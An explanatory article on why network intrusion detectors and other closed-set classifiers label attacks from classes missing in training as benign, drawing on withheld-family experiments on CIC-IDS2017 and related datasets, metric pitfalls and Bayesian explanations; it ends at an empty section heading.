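# Why classifiers label attacks from unseen classes as benign

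## What does a classifier do with an input from a class it never saw?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, and its developers train it on labeled examples of those classes. When an input belongs to a class that the developers left out, the classifier still gives it a label from the list, and that label is wrong.

Network intrusion detectors sort traffic into several classes of attack and one benign class for everything harmless. They often label attacks of a kind missing from the training data as benign, so they raise no alarm.

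### Scores, probabilities and the forced choice

A classifier works on features, which are numbers that describe the input: how many seconds a connection lasted, say, or how many packets it carried. From the features it computes one score per class. Most neural networks then turn the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. With $K$ classes and scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

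$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials are all positive and the denominator is their sum, so the $K$ probabilities always add up to one. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest score.

A detector with three classes might give an input scores of 2.0 for benign, 1.0 for denial of service and 0.5 for port scan. Softmax takes the exponentials, 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, and divides each by their sum. The probabilities are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so the label is benign. If an unfamiliar input fits every class badly and all three scores are ten lower, at −8.0, −9.0 and −9.5, the probabilities stay the same, because the factor of $e^{-10}$ in each exponential cancels in the division. Softmax keeps the differences between the scores but discards their overall level, which would have shown the bad fit to every class.

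"None of these" would need a share of the probability, and the known classes have already used up the whole of it. A flat result, one third for each class, might look like a substitute. But those same numbers also describe an input that sits midway between three known classes, and the highest-score rule picks a label anyway. (Some methods put a threshold on the top probability for this reason, with mixed success.)

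Classifiers that don't use softmax have the same problem. A decision tree, for example, sends every input to some leaf, and the leaves contain only training examples of the known classes. In *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization*, Cruz, Coleman and colleagues (2017) describe how conventional classifiers divide the entire feature space into regions, one or more per class, which can extend without limit beyond the training examples. A point far from all the data still falls inside one of these regions, and can even get a probability near 100% if the classifier derives its probabilities from the distance to the boundary.

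A closed-set classifier can output only the classes it was trained on, while an open-set classifier can also output "unknown". In the neighbouring field of identifying wireless devices by their signals, *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025) describes a rogue device that tries to join a network. A closed-set classifier assigns it to whichever legitimate device has the closest features, and so lets the attacker in. An open-set system first tests whether the device is legitimate, and only then identifies which one it is. *From Flows to Functions* (2025), on recognising internet-connected devices from their traffic, uses the same idea with a threshold. If the best match among the stored fingerprints is weak, the output is "UNKNOWN".

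### Network traffic as a classification problem

A network intrusion detection system is software that monitors traffic for attacks. Older systems compare traffic with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. Many newer ones learn from labelled examples instead, usually without using the content of the traffic. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: encryption hides the content, privacy rules restrict access to it, and busy links carry too much of it to inspect.

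Each input to the detector is a flow, a summary record of one network connection. It contains five values that identify the connection (the two addresses, the two port numbers and the protocol) and a set of statistics that describe it. CICFlowMeter, the program used for two of the datasets below, treats the direction of the first packet as "forward" and computes more than 80 features, including the duration, packet counts, packet sizes and gaps between packets, many separately for each direction. A flow over TCP, the protocol that opens and closes connections explicitly, normally ends when the connection closes. UDP has no closing step, so the program ends those flows after a timeout.

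Researchers usually group the attacks into families. In a denial-of-service (DoS) attack, the attacker makes a machine too busy to serve legitimate users; a distributed DoS (DDoS) attack does this from many machines. A port scan probes a machine for open services. A brute-force attack tries many passwords. A botnet is a set of infected machines that an attacker controls remotely. Web attacks exploit flaws in a website's code, for instance by entering database commands into a form.

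The benign class is defined only as traffic that is not an attack, as Wilkinson and Thomson (2025) point out in *What Does Normal Even Mean?* Email, browsing, streaming and downloads all share the one label. Wilkinson and Thomson ran clustering algorithms on the benign traffic in three standard datasets and found distinct groups in each, between three and six with the coarser method. But giving those groups their own labels did not make a classifier more accurate on the known classes. The benign class can also include flows that first had a different label. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) follows the dataset makers' advice and relabels all flows marked "Attempted" as benign.

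Nearly all the measurements on this subject come from a handful of public datasets.

- KDD'99 simulates the local network of a US Air Force base. According to the UCI KDD Archive's *Intrusion Detector Learning*, the training data contains 24 attack types and the test data adds 14 more that appear nowhere in training, so it posed the problem of unseen classes from the start. In 2009 Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, showed that 78% of its training records were duplicates, and released a reduced version, NSL-KDD, with 125,973 training and 22,544 test records.
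- UNSW-NB15 has nine attack categories. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CIC UNSW-NB15 Augmented Dataset* traces it to 100 gigabytes of traffic that its makers generated with a commercial tool and captured in two days. About 87% of its 2.5 million records are benign.
- CIC-IDS2017 covers five working days in July 2017. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* lists Monday as purely benign, with attacks on the other four days. The classes are very uneven: about 2.27 million benign flows, against 36 from the infiltration attack and 11 from Heartbleed, an attack on a flaw in encryption software.
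- CSE-CIC-IDS2018 repeats the exercise at a larger scale. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* describes a victim organisation of 420 machines and 30 servers, under attack from 50 machines in seven scenarios.

All of these datasets are old and contain staged attacks. El Mahdaouy and colleagues add that the two CIC datasets contain labelling errors and artificially separate attacks from benign traffic in time. Zaro's 2026 experiments use corrected releases, but the traffic in them is still from 2017 and 2018.

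### The withheld-class test

Nobody can collect labelled examples of attacks that do not exist yet. The standard substitute is to take a known attack and hide it from the classifier during training. Zaro's version, on CIC-IDS2017 with six attack families, goes like this:

1. Remove one family, say brute force, from the training data.
2. Train a new detector on benign traffic and the five families that are left.
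3. Run the detector on benign flows that it did not train on, and set the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores, so that about 1% of benign flows will trigger an alarm.
4. Run the detector on test flows from the missing family and count how many score above the threshold.
5. Put the family back, remove the next one, and repeat until each of the six has had its turn.

Zaro runs the whole cycle five times with different random samples because the result for a family can vary a lot depending on which flows are in the training set.

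The third step uses only benign flows because an operator facing an unknown attack has plenty of benign traffic to tune on but no examples of the attack. Using the withheld family to set the threshold would rely on information the operator lacks.

Souza, Pontes and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Open Set Energy-based Flow Classifier for Network Intrusion Detection*, ran the same kind of test on classifiers that predict the type of attack. They removed one attack class at a time from the training sets and kept it in the test sets. Three of their classifiers were ordinary closed-set ones, which choose the class with the highest score. These have no threshold to set, so training determines their false alarm rate. That makes two such classifiers harder to compare, because one may catch more unseen attacks only by raising more alarms on all traffic.

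How new the withheld class is depends on how finely the experimenter divides the attacks. Zaro puts all the denial-of-service tools in one family and removes them together. Souza and colleagues treat four such tools, Hulk, GoldenEye, slowloris and Slowhttptest, as separate classes, so a classifier trained without one of them still sees three similar tools, and their test should be easier for those attacks. Even in Zaro's version, DoS stays in the training data when DDoS is withheld, and the two have a lot in common. Other designs withhold only one family, as *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) does with DoS on CIC-IDS2017, and a result for one family is weak evidence about the others.

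The test also holds constant much that would change in practice. The withheld attack comes from the same network as the training data, and the same program extracts its features. Zaro counts this as a strength because it isolates the effect of the missing family, and it does help explain the error. But the test probably overestimates how well a detector will perform on a different network.

### What can happen to the withheld flows, and how to count it

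A classifier can do one of three things with a flow from an attack family withheld from training. It can label the flow as a different attack, label it benign, or, if it is an open-set classifier, reject it as unknown.

When a classifier gives an unseen attack the label of a different attack, the label is wrong but still triggers an alarm, because any label other than benign does. A brute-force flow labeled "DoS" therefore reaches an analyst, though the wrong diagnosis slows the analyst down and may prompt the wrong response. A flow labeled benign raises no alarm for an analyst to investigate. Souza and colleagues judge their closed-set classifiers on this basis, and consider the result ideal when no unseen attack is labeled benign, whatever other labels the attacks get.

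Suppose the test set holds 100 flows from a withheld family, and a closed-set classifier labels 60 of them benign, 30 DoS and 10 port scan. Three numbers describe the result:

- The accuracy on the family is 0%. It could not be anything else, since the right label is not on the list, and so this figure carries no information about the classifier.
- The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of attack flows that get any attack label. Here it is (30 + 10)/100 = 40%.
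- The benign misattribution rate is the share of the withheld family's flows that the classifier labels benign. Here it is 60%.

For a closed-set classifier, the detection rate and the benign misattribution rate always add up to 100%. An open-set classifier can also reject flows as unknown, so its two rates can add up to less. Suppose a closed-set classifier labels 60 of 100 flows from an unseen attack class as benign and 40 as known attacks. If an open-set classifier instead rejected 25 of these flows, 20 of those labeled benign and 5 of those labeled DoS, then 40 flows would be labeled benign, 35 would be labeled as attacks and 25 would be unknown. Whether the 25 rejected flows count as detected depends on whether anyone reviews them.

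Accuracy over the whole test set is not a much better guide than accuracy on the family. Zaro's test sets have 221 botnet flows out of about 54,600, so a detector that missed all of them would lose less than half a percentage point of overall accuracy.

The detection rate does not mean much without the false-positive rate, the share of benign flows that the detector flags as attacks. A classifier that labelled all traffic DoS would detect every attack, seen or unseen, but it would be useless because it would also flag every benign flow. Moving the threshold to detect more attacks also raises the false-positive rate. The threshold in use is the detector's operating point. Zaro's operating point gives a false-positive rate of 1%, or roughly 400 false alarms on the 40,000 benign flows in each test set.

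Many papers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign flow, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. The AUROC can be badly misleading for unseen attacks. If every flow in a withheld family scores above 95% of the benign flows and below the remaining 5%, the AUROC is 0.95. But a threshold that flags only 1% of benign flows is above every one of those attacks, so the detection rate is zero. Zaro reports a similar result for port scans that one of the detectors had not trained on, with an AUROC of 0.949 and a detection rate of about 10%. This happens because benign traffic has a long tail of odd but harmless flows, and an unseen attack has to look stranger than nearly all of them to be detected.

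Papers on open-set classifiers often compute a different AUROC, for separating unknown inputs from known ones, with benign traffic and known attacks together on the "known" side. Souza and colleagues do this in one experiment. A high value shows that the classifier can recognize unfamiliar inputs. It does not give the probability that an attack outranks a benign flow, so it is not comparable with an AUROC that does.

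A detector with only two classes, attack and benign, has the same problem. Cruz and colleagues rejected this simplification in 2017 because the two labels cover every possible flow but the training examples do not. "Attack" means, in effect, whatever resembles the families in the training data, so a new family can fall on the benign side of the boundary just as it can with a dozen classes. Zaro's main detectors all use two classes, and they miss large numbers of attacks from withheld families. Zaro also retrained two of them with one class per known family, flagging a flow if the highest-scoring class was an attack family, or if it was benign but with low confidence. On average, one of the two then caught more of the withheld attacks and the other caught fewer.

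## How often are withheld attacks labelled benign?

In Zaro's experiments, the most careful so far, the benign misattribution rate averaged over six withheld attack families was 24% for the best of four detectors and 77% for the worst. Rates for individual families ranged from 0% to 100%. All four detectors flagged every DDoS flow after training without DDoS, while one flagged no brute-force flows after training without brute force. Results vary similarly in other experiments, including one whose abstract reports a 1% detection rate for new attacks.

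### Six families and four detectors

Two of Zaro's detectors are built from decision trees. The random forest trains 100 trees on different random samples of the data and averages their predictions. The XGBoost model trains 300 trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The other two detectors are neural networks. The 1D-CNN slides small filters along the list of features, while the FT-Transformer turns each feature into a vector and learns which features to weigh together. With all six families in the training data, each of the four detectors caught at least 99.9% of attack flows at a false-positive rate of about 1%.

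The table gives the detection rate, in percent, for each family after Zaro withheld it. The detectors labelled the flows they missed as benign, so the benign misattribution rate is 100 minus the figure shown. "2017" is the corrected CIC-IDS2017, with five runs per figure, and "2018" is the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with three.

| Withheld family | Random forest, 2017 | Random forest, 2018 | XGBoost, 2017 | XGBoost, 2018 | 1D-CNN, 2017 | 1D-CNN, 2018 | FT-Transformer, 2017 |
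|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 98.8 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 99.3 | 4.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| DDoS | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.3 | 100.0 | 40.6 | 100.0 |
| Port scan | 48.1 | 44.5 | 9.7 | 17.9 | 5.8 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Brute force | 57.3 | 100.0 | 4.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Botnet | 94.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | 99.9 | 28.5 | 67.0 | 17.6 |
| Web attack | 58.8 | 55.7 | 8.7 | 14.5 | 16.3 | 38.8 | 6.2 |
| Mean | 76.2 | 83.3 | 40.2 | 71.0 | 25.8 | 28.5 | 22.8 |

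In the 2017 data, DDoS was the only family that all four detectors caught. Zaro attributes this to the similarity between the traffic statistics of DDoS floods and those of the DoS attacks still in the training data. The two tree detectors also caught DoS attacks after training on DDoS, but the neural networks caught only 4% of DoS flows.

The means depend on how the families are weighted. A plain mean gives the 32 web attack flows in each 2017 test set as much weight as the 5,000 DoS flows. Weighting by the number of flows raises the 2017 figures to 85% for the random forest, 70% for XGBoost and 37% for both neural networks, because DoS and DDoS then dominate. Leaving out the two small families, botnet and web attack, gives 76% for the random forest, 53% for XGBoost and 28% for both networks. The plain mean seems the better choice for a new attack, since nobody can know how much traffic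 it will produce. Under every weighting, the figures for the tree detectors are much higher than those for the networks.

Individual results changed more in the repeat on the 2018 data than the means suggest. XGBoost caught 100% of withheld brute force attacks and 99.9% of withheld botnet traffic, up from 4% and 21% on the first dataset under the same procedure. Whether unseen brute force passes as benign therefore depends on the detector, the network and the other attacks in training. The detectors missed port scans and web attacks more consistently, with none catching more than 59% of either in either dataset.

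The neural networks were small, and Zaro trained them for only ten passes over the data and notes that stronger ones may behave differently. The ranking of trees above networks is therefore less secure than the misses themselves, since even the random forest lost about half of the port scans. (Two detectors that trained on benign traffic alone did worse still, at 10.5% and 4.6% on average.)

### Packets instead of flows

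A flow record is complete only when the connection ends, so a detector that works on flows reacts late. *SAFE-NID* (Matejek, Gehani and colleagues, 2025) classified single packets instead. Its inputs were the first 1,500 bytes of a packet's content and a few header fields, excluding the addresses, which would have identified the attacking machines.

They trained three kinds of neural network to separate benign packets from attack packets, using half of the attack packets and an equal number of benign ones. With every attack type in the training data, all three were more than 99% accurate. Then they trained fourteen models on CIC-IDS2017, each without one attack type. According to the abstract, existing deep learning models classify only 1% of the novel attacks correctly. The results for the separate types look quite different. These are detection rates, in percent, for the convolutional network,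 averaged over ten random splits:

| Attack type | Test packets | In the training data | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web attack: brute force | 7,200 | 100.0 | 94.4 |
| Port scan | 208 | 98.6 | 80.6 |
| DoS Hulk | 373,670 | 100.0 | 75.3 |
| Web attack: cross-site scripting | 1,599 | 99.6 | 63.1 |
| DoS Slowhttptest | 2,953 | 99.8 | 52.5 |
| Web attack: SQL injection | 9 | 72.2 | 46.8 |
| DDoS | 110,080 | 100.0 | 21.5 |
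| DoS GoldenEye | 13,099 | 100.0 | 20.0 |
| DoS Slowloris | 11,796 | 100.0 | 17.4 |
| Botnet | 1,292 | 94.2 | 9.5 |
| Infiltration | 14,932 | 99.5 | 7.8 |
| FTP password guessing | 17,961 | 99.9 | 0.3 |
| SSH password guessing | 45,123 | 100.0 | 0.3 |
| Heartbleed | 10,090 | 44.2 | 0.02 |

Only three of the fourteen types fall below 1%, and five are above 50%. The plain mean is 35%, but the mean weighted by packets is 53% because DoS Hulk alone supplies six tenths of the attack packets. The abstract's figure probably describes infiltration and the two kinds of password guessing. Matejek and colleagues chose these three types for the rest of their study because each had many packets and a large drop in detection. Pooled, they give a rate of 1.7%. The abstract's 1% is much too low as a summary of how the networks treat new attacks in general.

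The false-positive rate here was not far from Zaro's. Matejek and colleagues set no threshold, and each network assigned each packet to the more probable of two classes. But the convolutional network with full training misclassified only 0.6% of a test set that was 98% benign, so it cannot have flagged much more than 0.6% of the benign packets.

Even so, the two studies found that different attacks get through. The packet networks missed nearly 80% of withheld DDoS packets, whereas all of Zaro's detectors caught every withheld DDoS flow in the same dataset. The packet networks did better than Zaro's detectors on port scans, but they were tested on very few. Matejek and colleagues dropped packets without content, which left only 417 port-scan packets from a dataset with about 159,000 port-scan flows.

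Having a similar attack in training also did not reliably lead to detection. The detection rate for withheld SSH password guessing was 0.3%, even though the training data still included FTP password guessing, which used the same tool, Patator, against a different service. The rate for withheld web brute force was 94%, with the other two web attacks still in training.

### Classifiers that name the attack

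All the detectors so far have two classes, benign and attack. Souza and colleagues tested classifiers that name the type of attack. Their 2021 results differed widely between three closed-set classifiers: a decision tree, a support vector machine (SVM) and a plain neural network. The decision tree, their clearest example of the problem, did very well on known attacks but mistook new ones for benign traffic. The SVM, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between classes, was the least likely to miss an unseen attack. Most of the classifiers in the test had difficulty with botnet traffic, port scans and web attacks.

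The SVM may have succeeded partly because it raises more alarms on all traffic. Indirect evidence comes from F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flows given a label that belong to that class) and recall (the share of the class's flows that get the label). In the ordinary test, with nothing withheld, the tree scored 0.994 on the benign class and the SVM 0.902, which is compatible with flagging as much as 18% of benign flows. The SVM was also poor at naming the known attacks, with an average F1 over all classes of 0.49 against the tree's 0.73. Souza and colleagues call the SVM the best of the classifiers from a security point of view, but it is hard to know how much of its lead would remain if the classifiers had the same false-positive rate.

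They capped every class at 5,000 training flows, which left the benign class with only about a tenth of the total, and the tree still labelled unseen attacks benign. Matejek and colleagues trained on equal numbers of benign and attack packets and also found large losses. An excess of benign training examples therefore cannot be the whole explanation for why unseen attacks are so often labelled benign.

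The pattern extends beyond office networks to industrial control systems. *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) reports detection rates between 3.2% and 14.7% for some withheld attack types.

### Why the measurements disagree

Some of the disagreement is due to chance. In one of Zaro's five runs, the FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of withheld botnet flows, and in the other four it caught none, so its mean of 17.6% does not match any single run. The random forest caught between 80.8% and 85.1% of withheld port scans in two runs, and between 22.9% and 25.9% in the other three.

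The instability more likely comes from training than from small test sets, since it also affected port scans, which had 2,309 test flows compared with botnet's 221. If a family's flows lie close together in the feature space, a small shift in the decision boundary can change the label of nearly all of them. Matejek and colleagues also report unstable results for withheld Slowloris packets, with a mean of 17% and a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across ten splits. Many papers report only a single training run, which is weak evidence of how a classifier treats any one family.

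A classifier can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks from an unseen class. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on the unseen port scans but detected only 10% of them, and its other results follow the same pattern. Averaged over the six families, its AUROC was slightly higher than the random forest's (0.966 versus 0.963), but at a 1% false-positive rate the random forest caught nearly twice as many of the unseen attacks.

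*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which botnet and infiltration traffic from CIC-IDS2017 were withheld from training together. At their ordinary decision thresholds, a random forest and LightGBM, a close relative of XGBoost, caught none of the 159 withheld flows. LightGBM nevertheless had an AUROC of 0.755, and the F1 score weighted by class size stayed above 0.97 because 99.9% of the test flows were benign.

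Zaro's random forest caught 94% of withheld botnet flows while the other random forest caught nothing, so one result does not reliably predict the other. The threshold probably explains part of the difference, as a detector tuned to a 1% false-positive rate may flag flows that score below the ordinary cut-off. It cannot explain all of it, because the random forest that caught nothing had an AUROC of 0.431, which means that attacks tended to score lower than benign flows. The data preparation and features also differed, and 157 of the 159 flows came from one botnet.

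A random split of the data can put one of two nearly identical flows from an attack session in the training set and the other in the test set, which inflates results for known attacks. It cannot leak a withheld family into training, but it does make the benign test traffic more familiar than future traffic would be. Zaro checked the effect by training on the earliest 70% of each family and of the benign traffic, and testing on the latest 30%. Mean detection of withheld families fell from 76.2% to 69.6% for the random forest, from 40.2% to 37.2% for XGBoost and from 25.8% to 18.2% for the 1D-CNN. The false-positive rate rose to between 1.4% and 1.6%. The random split had therefore made the detectors look better, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

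Detectors in use face both problems at once, since traffic changes gradually and new attacks appear. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) separates the two with three ways of splitting CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which has fifteen classes in this version:

1. A random split, with 60% of the flows for training.
2. A split in time within each class, so that the earliest 60% of every class is for training and the latest 40% for testing.
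3. A single cut in time across the whole dataset. Because the attacks ran on different days, this leaves seven attack classes out of the training data.

A random forest's macro-F1, the unweighted average of F1 over the classes, was 0.81 with the first split, 0.79 with the second and 0.02 with the third. LightGBM and a neural network scored almost the same. The second split also tests on later traffic, so gradual change can explain very little of the drop with the third split, and the missing classes explain most of it.

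A closed-set classifier scores zero on a class it cannot output, wherever the flows end up, so that score alone does not show that the missing attacks were labelled benign. Two of the reported numbers together do show it. The random forest flagged only 0.11% of benign flows, so its recall on the benign class was 99.9%. If it had also kept attacks out of that class, the benign F1 would have been close to 1, which would have raised the average F1 over fifteen classes to about 0.067 by itself. The actual average was 0.021, so the benign F1 was at most 15 × 0.021, or about 0.32. With recall at 99.9%, that implies a precision of at most about 19%, so at least four out of five flows that the random forest labelled benign were attacks.

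On the corrected version of this dataset, Zaro's random forest detected 83% of the flows in a withheld family. The split by time is a harder test because it removes seven classes from training at once. Two of them are DDoS tools and one is SSH password guessing, so the training data contains fewer attacks similar to the unseen ones. Withholding one family at a time assumes that the defender already has examples of every other family.

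Some apparent misses are errors in the data. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) held out whole attack campaigns so that related flows never appeared in both training and test data. On the original CIC-IDS2017, the best F1 for separating attacks from benign traffic fell from 0.997 under a random split to 0.596, and the detector with that score caught 47% of the attacks. On the corrected release, the same procedure gave an F1 of 0.949, and the detector caught 91%.

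This test is milder than withholding a family, because other tools of the same kind often stay in the training data. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because Campos kept only the successful attacks from the corrected release. Still, the difference is large enough to give reason to distrust measurements on the original flow records, including those of Souza and colleagues. Zaro used the corrected releases throughout, so bad labels are much less likely to explain the misses in that study.

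### Is a withheld family a zero-day attack?

Researchers often call these experiments zero-day tests. In Zaro's paper, the term means an attack family absent from training. Security practitioners use it differently. The US standards institute NIST defines a zero-day attack as one that exploits a previously unknown hardware, firmware or software vulnerability. The name refers to defenders having had zero days to fix it.

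In *Zero Day Attacks*, Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026) collected 937 records of zero-day vulnerabilities from two public databases and their own set of 42 incidents. They concluded that zero-day attacks exploit new vulnerabilities but that the attackers' behaviour is usually familiar.

Their main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library. An attacker could send a server specially written text, and when the library recorded it, it would look up an address in the text and could run code from there. Attackers have long tried to run their own code on other people's machines, and only the route through a logging library was new. The flaw had existed for more than eight years.

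On this definition, several of the withheld families are not zero-day attacks. Password guessing and port scanning, for example, require no unknown vulnerability. The experiments measure how well classifiers detect unfamiliar attack behaviour, and a high miss rate there does not translate directly into a miss rate for zero-day exploits.

The evidence for the objection is weaker than the total of 937 records makes it seem. Both public databases include only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before disclosure, so every record in them involves an unknown vulnerability by definition. The claim about familiar behaviour rests mainly on descriptions of the 42 incidents. Jibunoh and colleagues did not run detectors on the exploits' traffic.

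Even if they are right, it is not obvious whether the withheld-family tests exaggerate the problem or understate it. A detector has a fair chance of catching an attack that exploits a new vulnerability if the attacker then does things the detector was trained on. *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) reports a similar result for a system that detects injection attacks, in which an attacker hides commands in the input to a web application. The system was trained on other injection attacks but not on injection into LDAP, a protocol for querying directories of users. It still labelled 91% of 131 LDAP injections as attacks.

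On the other hand, Jibunoh and colleagues also list real zero-days, including Heartbleed, whose activity often looks statistically normal. Heartbleed is also in CIC-IDS2017, and Matejek and colleagues' network detected 0.02% of its packets when they withheld it from training and only 44% when they trained on it. For an exploit like this, training on examples would only partly fix the problem. Heartbleed is a single attack with 11 flows in the original dataset, so it cannot show how common such exploits are.

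A real new attack may also arrive on a network unlike the one in the training data, a difference the withheld-family test is designed to exclude. A change of network can make a classifier miss even familiar attacks. Campos trained XGBoost on CIC-IDS2017 and tested it on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where most of the attacks come from the same tools. XGBoost caught 23.5% of the attacks, and a random forest caught 68.3%.

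Matejek and colleagues tested a larger change by training classifiers on one of two datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15, and testing them on the other. Classifiers trained on CIC-IDS2017 labelled 96% of UNSW-NB15's benign packets correctly and caught between 0.3% and 10.6% of each attack category. Those trained on UNSW-NB15 labelled 82% of CIC-IDS2017's benign packets as attacks, but still labelled 99.95% of the SSH password guessing as benign. When a classifier mislabels an unfamiliar attack on a familiar network, it usually labels it benign. If the network is unfamiliar too, the classifier can make errors in both directions, because the benign traffic is also new to it.

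## Why does the commonest class win when the evidence is weak?

A classifier trained mostly on benign data favors the benign label unless an input gives strong evidence of an attack. An unfamiliar attack may give little evidence for any known class, so this bias can decide the label. The bias probably explains some of the missed attacks, but not the worst cases, since detectors trained on equal numbers of benign and attack examples make the same error. Benign traffic is also more varied than any one attack, and a classifier can assign unusual inputs to a widely spread class even when that class is no more common than the others in the training data.

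### The head start in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an input $x$ belongs to class $k$:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid k)\,P(k)}{\sum_j P(x \mid j)\,P(j)}$$

The likelihood $P(x \mid k)$ is how often class $k$ produces inputs like $x$. The class prior $P(k)$ is the share of the training data that belongs to class $k$. Most neural classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the correct class. Minimising this loss pushes the outputs towards $P(k \mid x)$, which is proportional to $P(x \mid k)P(k)$, so the outputs come to reflect the prior even though no one added it explicitly.

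Suppose the training data is 95% benign, 4% DoS and 1% port scan, and an input has a likelihood of one in a million under each class. Because the likelihood is the same for every class, it cancels, which leaves probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. The classifier therefore labels the input benign with 95% confidence, even though the input fits none of its classes. The result would be the same if each likelihood were one in a billion.

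The classifier chooses DoS over benign only if the input is more than 0.95/0.04 = 23.75 times as likely under DoS as under benign. For a port scan the factor is 95. An input that is ten times as likely under DoS as under either of the other classes is therefore still labelled benign. Multiplying each prior by the relative likelihood gives 0.95 for benign, 0.40 for DoS and 0.01 for port scan, so the probability of benign is 0.70. With equal priors, the classifier would have chosen DoS, with a probability of 0.83.

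For known traffic, favoring the most common class is correct if the class shares in operation match those in training. In that case, 95% of the inputs that are equally likely under all three classes are benign, so labeling them benign minimizes errors. But the denominator has no term for an unseen attack. Suppose 0.1% of traffic is a new attack and an input is 10,000 times as likely under that attack as under any known class. The correct probability of the new attack is then 10/(10 + 0.999), or about 91%. A closed-set classifier leaves out the 10 and divides all the probability among the known classes.

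### Drift towards the best constant prediction

Bayes' rule describes an ideal classifier, and a trained network could behave quite differently on inputs far from its training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that a network's predictions often move towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. That constant is usually close to the single prediction that would give the lowest average loss if it were used for every training example.

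Under cross-entropy, the best constant is the list of class frequencies. If class $k$ has a share $\pi_k$ of the training data and the network always predicts probabilities $p_k$, its average loss is

$$-\sum_k \pi_k \log p_k = -\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k + \sum_k \pi_k \log \frac{\pi_k}{p_k}$$

Only the last sum depends on the prediction. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when $p_k = \pi_k$ for every class and positive otherwise. With class shares of 95%, 4% and 1%, always predicting those shares gives an average loss of 0.22, while always predicting one third for each class gives 1.10. A network that converges to the best constant prediction on this data therefore assigns a probability of 95% to benign.

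Kang and colleagues trained convolutional networks and a transformer on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews, using three different loss functions. They then tested the networks on shifted versions of the data, such as sketches of objects the networks had learned from photographs. To measure the shift, they trained a small classifier to tell the shifted data from the training data. A score of 0.5 means it could not tell them apart, and 1 means it always could. The higher this score, the closer the networks' predictions generally came to the best constant prediction, and the trend was similar across loss functions and network types.

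Kang and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant, called a bias. The weights respond strongly to only a few directions, and training inputs lie mostly along those. Shifted inputs lie along them less, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced something close to the best constant prediction.

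In two of their tests, some altered inputs moved predictions away from the constant instead of towards it. Images of digits altered to fool the classifier produced a stronger signal than ordinary digits, and predictions further from the constant. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, blurring the photographs moved predictions towards the constant, but adding speckled noise moved them away, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus contain an exaggerated version of something the network learned, and the network then gives a definite answer. A flood of packets from a new tool might likewise get a definite answer from a detector trained on other floods.

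The drift can change decisions as well as probabilities. In another experiment, the networks predicted the reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant choice is to abstain. These networks abstained more often as the images became stranger. Ordinary classifiers, whose best constant prediction is a mixture of class labels, almost never did. For a detector trained on mostly benign traffic, the best constant prediction raises no alarm.

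Applying this to intrusion detection is an inference, for several reasons:

- The shifted images still belonged to known classes, whereas a withheld attack does not. The closest match is a pair of datasets in which the classes stay the same but the subclasses are new, which is like withholding one DoS tool and training on the others.
- Some of the main examples have no common class to favour. CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, has equally many images in each of its ten classes, so its best constant is 10% for each.
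- The finding is for neural networks with high-dimensional inputs. A packet of 1,500 bytes qualifies, but a flow record with about 80 features is much smaller, and decision trees have no layers through which a signal could shrink.

The second of these matters most here because, on balanced data, a network whose scores all shrink to zero also gives every class the same probability. A drift towards the class frequencies therefore looks the same as a loss of signal. On skewed data the two would differ, since zero scores would still give every class the same probability. Kang and colleagues raise the loss of signal as an alternative explanation, and their evidence against it comes from networks that predict a number together with its uncertainty. The predicted uncertainty grew with the shift, which would not happen if the outputs were shrinking to zero.

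If the drift does occur in detectors, a partial drift can be enough to change a label. The benign head start over DoS is log 23.75, or about 3.2. Suppose a flow's features add 6 to the DoS score relative to benign. That exceeds 3.2, so the flow is labeled DoS. If the signal shrinks by half in the network while the head start stays the same, the features add only 3 and the label becomes benign.

### Evidence from imbalanced image data

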